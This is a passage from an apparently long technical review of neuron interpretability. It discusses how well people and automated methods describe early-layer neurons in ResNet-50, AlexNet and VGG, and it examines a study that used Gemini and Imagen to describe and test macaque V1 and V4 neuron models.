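However, neurons near the input can score highly even when the network has learned nothing. The average score was above chance in a ResNet-50 with random weights, whose neurons responded largely to colour. During the first round of training, scores rose sharply in later layers but not in early ones. An early neuron can therefore be predictable just because its top photographs are all the same colour.

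People may also rely more on visible similarity in early layers. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the human choices with LPIPS, an older measure that compares an image network's responses to two pictures. LPIPS matched people's choices best in the two earliest groups of layers they tested in ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71. That is far from perfect, but it suggests that for early neurons people can often match colours and patterns without recognising or naming an object.

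### Right answers without understanding the neuron

Participants can also choose correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other must be the answer. To measure this effect, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

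The real baseline for ResNet-50 is therefore nearer 60% than 50%. It differs between networks and may differ between layers, but Colin and colleagues did not break down their results by layer. If elimination is easier in early layers, for example because the weakly activating photographs are all smooth and plain, the published accuracies overstate how well people understand those neurons. The automated score has the same weakness, because it increases with the match between q⁻ and E⁻ even if q⁺ looks no more like one set than the other.

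Accuracy also depends on using extreme photographs. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks with less extreme pairs, and accuracy fell sharply even when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of a neuron's responses instead of the very top. This limitation could matter more for early neurons, because the photographs that most strongly activate a conv1 neuron account for very little of its effect on the network.

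Another version of the task tests whether people know which part of a photograph activates a neuron. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), 323 crowd workers saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Accuracy was about 67% with natural reference images and 60% with none, so the references helped only a little.

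Results varied widely among the 18 neurons, and two neurons from each of the nine layers are too few to compare one layer with another. The task is also poorly suited to early neurons. The square covered about 16% of the picture, so if a photograph is striped from edge to edge, the square hides about the same amount of the stripes in either position. People tended to score higher when the two squares had very different effects.

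### Recognising familiar objects in AlexNet

A study of AlexNet seems to show a much larger gap between the output layer and the rest. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) generated 100 synthetic images for each neuron and asked five or six people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The study covered conv5, fc6 (the hidden layer after conv5, whose neurons each produce a single number instead of a map) and the output layer.

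| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

When people consistently saw an object in an output-layer neuron's images, the name they gave it matched the class of the neuron's most activating photograph 95.4% of the time, compared with 34.1% for neurons in conv5.

However, the instructions told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A neuron whose images all showed perfect vertical stripes would count as a failure, even if everyone who saw them could predict its responses. Conv5 and fc6 are also late layers, so the results show a difference between the output layer, which is trained to identify named objects, and hidden layers in general. They do not show that early neurons are harder to understand than late ones.

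By contrast, people gave valid descriptions for 76% of conv5 neurons in the scene-trained AlexNet in 2017, when they looked at real photographs and could name patterns as well as objects. The difference in training alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

### Two neurons with the same best picture

Even a clear picture of what most activates a neuron can leave out part of its function. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis et al., 2018) illustrates this with two types of cell in the mammalian visual cortex. A simple cell works much like a single Gabor filter, so it responds to stripes of a particular angle, width and phase. A complex cell also responds to stripes of a particular angle and width, but at any phase.

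In the standard model of a complex cell, two Gabor filters with phases 90 degrees apart each respond to the stripes, and the cell adds the squares of their responses. If the stripes are φ degrees away from the first filter's preferred phase, the responses are proportional to cos φ and sin φ. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the sum is the same for every phase. A simple cell's response is cos φ, with negative values set to zero.

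Real complex cells are probably less exact. The last row below uses invented numbers for a cell that stays above 80% of its maximum.

| Shift from the preferred phase | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex cell, exact model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complex cell, less exact | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A search for the picture that most strongly activates each cell would find the same one for the simple cell and the less exact complex cell, for example a light vertical line between two dark ones. A caption of that picture would also be the same for both, although the simple cell does not respond to most of the pictures that activate the complex cell. English can easily express the difference by describing the complex cell's pictures as "vertical stripes in any position", but the best picture does not show that the position can vary.

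Cadena and colleagues therefore searched for a set of pictures that all activate a neuron strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. In a middle layer of VGG-19, a network with 19 layers, they could at least double the smallest difference between any two pictures in a set, and for some neurons increase it up to a hundredfold, while losing no more than 10% of the response. One neuron responded to a dark grid at any angle and position on a brighter background of any colour. Another responded only when the lower part of its window contained a round shape, which could vary in size and colour. Neurons whose responses did not depend on phase were much rarer in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50.

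Choosing between two photographs would not reveal the difference either, because the task uses a neuron's average response over the whole picture, and phase hardly affects that average. Someone could therefore predict both neurons perfectly without knowing that they differ.

Looking only at extremes can mislead people about late neurons too. For one fc6 neuron in AlexNet, Gale and colleagues found that 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies. But there were 1,241 monarch photographs in total, and 72 of them produced no response.

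### Predictable neurons with poor labels

If people can predict an early neuron's responses from pictures but its label is poor, the problem must lie in the wording, the vocabulary, the labelling method or the test of the label, rather than in the neuron itself. This pattern seems to be common in the early layers that researchers have tested. In most networks, people predicted early neurons about as well as late ones, but CLIP-Dissect's labels matched the responses of early neurons much less well than those of late ones. These results come from different tests and mostly different neurons, so the comparison is rough. Researchers could make a better one by labelling the neurons in the 2023 study's public dataset, which people have already tried to predict.

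Good predictions don't prove that English lacks the right words, because someone who picks the striped photograph might say "stripes" if asked. Researchers could test this by repeating the task with a written description in place of the reference images, as Laina and colleagues did for groups of pictures. If people did well with an expert's phrase but badly with the automatic label, the problem would be the labelling method.

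The new photographs would need to be chosen carefully. A choice between a blue car and a diver in green water would distinguish "blue" from "underwater", but a coral reef and a brown field would not, because the reef fits both.

Colin and colleagues showed participants pictures that strongly activated a feature, then asked them either to click where they expected it to appear in a new photograph or to describe it in their own words. Across six vision transformers, networks whose features were easier to locate also tended to have features that people described more accurately and consistently. The study covered only the final layers, so early layers may differ. If words were the main obstacle in early layers, people would click in the right places but struggle to agree on a description.

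## Describing early and mid-level neurons of the monkey visual cortex

Most of the methods covered so far describe a neuron in a word or short phrase. Longer descriptions might work better in early layers, where single words often fail. *Letting the neural code speak*, by Lad and colleagues at Stanford (May 2026), tested paragraph-long descriptions of neurons in two areas of the macaque brain. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and its neurons respond mainly to edges and stripes. V4 is a mid-level area whose neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The researchers used the same method on 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

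### Network models of monkey neurons

All the responses used to test these descriptions come from network models of the neurons, not from monkeys viewing the pictures. The study is relevant to convolutional networks for this reason.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), monkeys looked at thousands of photographs for 120 milliseconds each while probes recorded their neurons. The researchers then trained models to predict the recorded responses. The V1 model uses the early part of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and the V4 model uses a ResNet50 up to the first block of layer3. For each monkey neuron, the model learns a position in the picture and a weighted sum of the network's channels at that position.

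A modelled neuron combines many channels of a convolutional network at one position instead of averaging them over the whole image, so its response can change a lot with the phase of the stripes in the image.

Both papers say that the V1 model uses the first layer of ConvNeXt, but the methods section of Karantzas and colleagues specifies a block that appears to belong to the second of the network's four stages. The V1 model is therefore probably closer to layer1 or layer2 of a ResNet than to conv1. The V4 model corresponds to a middle layer, so the study compares early neurons with middle ones and has no equivalent of the output layer.

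The two samples were also filtered to different degrees. The researchers kept only neurons whose responses the model predicted well, which left at least 84% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons. If neurons that are hard to model are also hard to describe, this filtering makes V4 neurons seem easier to describe, relative to V1 neurons, than they are.

### From photographs to a paragraph and back

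The procedure has six steps:

1. A program runs 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the model and selects the 15 that activate the neuron most. For neurons that are active enough to be suppressed, it also selects the 15 that activate them least.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, writes a paragraph about each photograph. The instructions ask for exact shades, textures, orientations and proportions, so that someone could recreate the picture from the words alone.
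3. Gemini condenses the 15 captions into one paragraph about the neuron. It covers the feature, what can vary, and the feature's size, position and contrast with the background.
4. Gemini turns this description into 15 prompts, and the text-to-image model Imagen 4.0 draws one picture for each.
5. The program rotates each picture through a full circle, shifts it by up to 1.5% of its width and rescales it by up to 10%. It keeps the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest if the description is of suppressing images.
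6. The program ranks that response among the responses to the 1.2 million photographs. The description succeeds if its best picture passes a chosen percentile, such as the 95th.

Gemini gets only one attempt at a description, whereas LINE can revise its proposals. Gemini works from captions in step 3 because models like it have trouble finding what many pictures have in common, especially when that is a low-level feature.

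The instructions in step 3 should prevent some errors that other methods produce. They call for concrete visual terms, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" instead of "a tool", which should make correlated-object errors less likely. They also call for a description of what can vary without reducing the response, which a caption of a single best picture would leave out.

Lad and colleagues checked the captions by having Imagen redraw photographs from them. In both areas, the redrawn pictures resembled the originals much more than random photographs. But they measured resemblance with DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and fine details varied. A redrawn picture with the right object but a slightly wrong edge angle could pass this check and still fail to activate a V1 neuron.

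The V1 descriptions mostly mentioned oriented edges, spatial frequency and whether the feature was lighter or darker than its surroundings. Neuroscientists already knew that V1 neurons respond to these properties, so the researchers treat the match as evidence that the method works. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the instructions explicitly ask about orientation and contrast.

### Exciting and suppressing descriptions

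The table shows the share of neurons for which the best generated picture passed each threshold. For the baseline, the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled random photographs in the same way.

| | V1, described | V1, random | V4, described | V4, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exciting images** | | | | |
| Above the 90th percentile | 98.4% | 43.1% | 99.5% | 33.2% |
| Above the 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
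| Above the 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| **Suppressing images** | | | | |
| Below the 10th percentile | 59.5% | 43.8% | 99.4% | 45.2% |
| Below the 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| Below the 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

Descriptions of the images that excite a neuron worked about as well in V1 as in V4. This is good evidence that words can capture what early neurons respond to. One word may be too little to describe a middle-layer neuron, as Oikarinen and Weng suspected, but a paragraph seems to be enough for most of these V4 neurons.

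Descriptions of suppressing images worked for nearly all the tested neurons in V4 but for little more than half in V1.

### How hard was the test in V1?

The 95th percentile is a fairly low threshold, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs are above it, so a picture can pass while activating the neuron much less than the 15 photographs on which the description is based do.

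Rotating Imagen's pictures makes up for its inability to draw edges at a chosen angle, but it also supplies information that the description may have left out. A full turn supplies the angle and, for a simple edge, which side is light, because turning the picture upside down swaps the two sides. A description could therefore get both the angle and the light side wrong and still succeed.

The search supplies much less information about size. If the stripes in a picture repeat every 10 pixels, rescaling can change the spacing only to between 9 and 11 pixels. The description and Imagen together must therefore get the width of the stripes roughly right. This suggests that words such as "fine" and "broad" convey something useful about V1 neurons.

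It is unclear how much the rotation matters, because every published success rate is for pictures after the search. Lad and colleagues report that the search improved responses less in V1 than in V4, which is surprising if V1 neurons are more sharply tuned to orientation.

Counting only the best picture also makes the test easier. Suppose one of a description's 15 pictures reaches the 97th percentile and the other 14 are at the 50th. The description would pass a threshold set at the 95th percentile. Its CoSy AUC would be 0.53, barely above chance, because that AUC equals the average percentile of all the pictures.

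Random photographs would also pass often if only the best of 15 counted. By definition, a random photograph has a 5% chance of being above the 95th percentile, so the chance that at least one of 15 passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

The published baseline for V1 is only 8.1%, even with rotation, so it cannot be the rate for the best of 15 random photographs. The paper does not explain how the researchers combined the random pictures for each neuron. The next table compares the V1 results with the calculated rates for the best of 15 random photographs without rotation.

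| Most extreme share of photographs | V1, exciting | V1, suppressing | Best of 15 random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 59.5% | 79% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 56.6% | 54% |
| 1% | 80.6% | 47.8% | 14% |

Rotation would raise the rates in the last column. If rotating a photograph were worth four independent tries, for example, the rates would be 95% for the 5% threshold and 45% for the 1% threshold. The 96.1% result would then be close to chance, but 80.6% would still be far above it. The 80.6% result, for the 99th percentile, is therefore better evidence that the V1 descriptions work.

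A stricter baseline would use pictures generated from the description of a different V1 neuron. Karantzas and colleagues found that photographs that strongly activate one neuron also tend to activate many others in the same area. If another neuron's description did almost as well after rotation, the words would mainly convey "a clear edge", which fits many V1 neurons but does little to distinguish between them.

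### Do the descriptions tell neurons apart?

Lad and colleagues compared the similarities between neurons before and after the descriptions. For each neuron, they took eight of the photographs that activated it most and calculated the average response to them of every neuron in the area. This gives a list of 438 numbers for each V1 neuron. Two neurons are similar if their lists are correlated.

The researchers then repeated the calculation with pictures generated from each neuron's description. Across all pairs of neurons, the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. Both are well above chance, since shuffling the neurons produced values above 0.03 less than 5% of the time.

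Suppose neurons A and B prefer vertical edges and neuron C prefers horizontal ones. In the original photographs, A is similar to B and different from C. If the descriptions mention only "a sharp edge", the generated pictures have edges at arbitrary angles, and A is no more similar to B than to C. All three descriptions could still pass the percentile test, because rotating the pictures would produce the right angle for each neuron. The paper does not specify whether the pictures in the similarity test were rotated. If they were not, the correlation in V1 should be lower.

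The researchers also measured how well the original similarities between neurons matched those at intermediate steps. To do this, they represented pictures with DINOv3 and texts with Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model.

| Correlation with the original similarities | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Captions of the photographs | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Condensed descriptions | 0.23 | 0.36 |
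| Generated pictures | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Neurons' responses to generated pictures | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The largest drop in V1, from 0.51 to 0.23, comes when Gemini condenses the captions, but condensing them makes no difference in V4. The uncondensed captions are also in English and match the V1 neurons better than the V4 neurons, so putting pictures into words does not in itself seem to be the main problem in V1.

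The drop may have other causes. A small language model may treat "a steep diagonal edge" and "a shallow diagonal edge" as nearly the same text. The captions also name objects, and photographs of the same kind of object often share textures and spatial frequencies. The instructions for condensing the captions discourage object names, which makes the description more accurate but removes these indirect clues to texture and spatial frequency.

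### What it means to suppress a neuron

Many visual neurons fire at a steady rate even when a monkey looks at a blank grey screen, and an image can suppress such a neuron by lowering that rate. Lad and colleagues tested descriptions of what suppresses a neuron on 343 V1 neurons and 166 V4 neurons. They left out neurons that respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest.

This suppression occurs in live neurons as well as in the models. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) used a model to choose images that should suppress particular V4 neurons, then showed them to a monkey. The typical response was at about the 5th percentile of responses to random photographs. For V1, Karantzas and colleagues compared the models' predictions with recorded responses to 75 test photographs. The image with the weakest predicted response usually reduced the neuron's activity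 below its resting level.

The comparison with convolutional networks is less direct here because these networks usually set negative values to zero. Gondur and colleagues measured the skewness of responses. Skewness is near 0 for a neuron that some images strongly excite and others strongly suppress, and about 2 or more for one that responds in only one direction. The median skewness was 1.17 for V1 neurons, 0.99 for an early layer of ResNet50 and 4.43 for a late one. The V1 results on suppression are therefore more relevant to early layers than to late ones.

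Suppressing images also seem less useful for explaining network neurons to people. Gondur and colleagues gave people a two-image task like the one Borowski and colleagues used. People did best on models of V4 neurons when they had seen both exciting and suppressing examples, but on ResNet50 neurons they did about as well with exciting examples alone. The poor descriptions of images that suppress V1 neurons therefore don't imply that ordinary descriptions of early network neurons will be poor, since those cover only exciting images.

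### Why suppressing descriptions fail in V1

About 80% of the V1 neurons whose suppressing descriptions passed at the 10th percentile also passed at the 1st, the same proportion as in V4. The descriptions therefore work as well as in V4 for roughly 60% of V1 neurons and fail completely for the rest. Across all V1 neurons, they pass at the 10th percentile less often than the best of 15 random photographs would. When a description fails, all 15 of its pictures probably share the same mistake.

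Lad and colleagues suggest several possible causes:

- Many different stimuli may suppress a V1 neuron, and a single description may not cover them.
- The text that models learn from may rarely specify properties such as exact orientation and spatial frequency.
- Current models may be unable to represent or draw these properties, even if the prompt specifies them.
- Language itself may be too coarse.

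They conclude that their experiments cannot determine which of these is responsible, or whether several are.

The first cause is not fully convincing, because if a description covers only one of the many ways to suppress a neuron, pictures of that one way should still suppress it. The explanation makes more sense if the 15 photographs are so different that Gemini blends them into a description that matches none of them. But Karantzas and colleagues found that the most suppressing images resembled one another more than random images did for 281 of 315 V1 neurons. The same was true of the most exciting images for 293 neurons, which is only slightly more. They measured resemblance with DreamSim, which they warn captures low-level features poorly, so the images may still differ in ways that matter to V1 neurons.

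Lad and colleagues also suggest that an imprecise picture is more likely to suppress a neuron than to excite it, because so many stimuli suppress it. If so, suppressing neurons in V1 should be easier than exciting them, but they found the opposite.

The second cause fits Wu and colleagues' finding that ordinary photo captions rarely describe texture. But it does not explain why descriptions of what excites the neurons did so well, since these also depend on edges and spatial frequencies. Rotation could explain part of the difference if suppression depends more on properties that rotation cannot change, such as stripe width.

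It is hard to tell whether language is too coarse, because the procedure restricts the language. The prompts for Imagen must describe orientation and scale in words instead of numbers, so they cannot specify an exact angle such as "30 degrees". The researchers also refined their instructions on a few V4 neurons, and the example description they gave Gemini describes a dark object on a pale background. Instructions written for V1 might produce better V1 descriptions. Lad and colleagues did not test how much the results depend on the wording.

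### Steering image generators without words

A study that used no descriptions gives the third cause some support. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, connected live monkey neurons to two image generators. A search program adjusted the generators' inputs to produce pictures that made a neuron fire more. The generators were BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects, and DeePSim, whose pictures look more like textures.

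The table shows how many searches significantly increased a neuron's firing rate. The last row covers the posterior inferotemporal cortex, which processes visual signals after V4.

| | Object generator | Texture generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| V4 | 20 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 65 of 106 | 67 of 106 |

Language cannot have caused the failures in V1, because the neurons' firing rates guided the search directly. A generator that specialises in realistic objects can therefore be a poor tool for studying early neurons, even with a good description.

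Imagen may not have the same weakness. BigGAN is an older and much less flexible generator, and the V1 result comes from only ten searches. BigGAN may also be able to generate what V1 neurons respond to, even though the searches failed to find it. Before the search began, BigGAN's pictures activated V1 neurons more than DeePSim's did.

In convolutional networks, by contrast, Wang and Ponce found that the texture generator produced stronger responses in every layer they tested, including the final classification layer. An object generator's weakness with textures could therefore lower scores throughout a network without creating a gap between early and late layers.

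Replacing Imagen with a simple drawing program would help separate the causes in V1. Gemini could convert a description into the angle, width and phase of the stripes, which the program would draw as a Gabor pattern. If the drawings suppressed neurons that Imagen's pictures did not, the description was adequate and Imagen caused the failure. If the drawings also failed to suppress the neurons, researchers could write their own descriptions of the same 15 photographs and test them with the same program.
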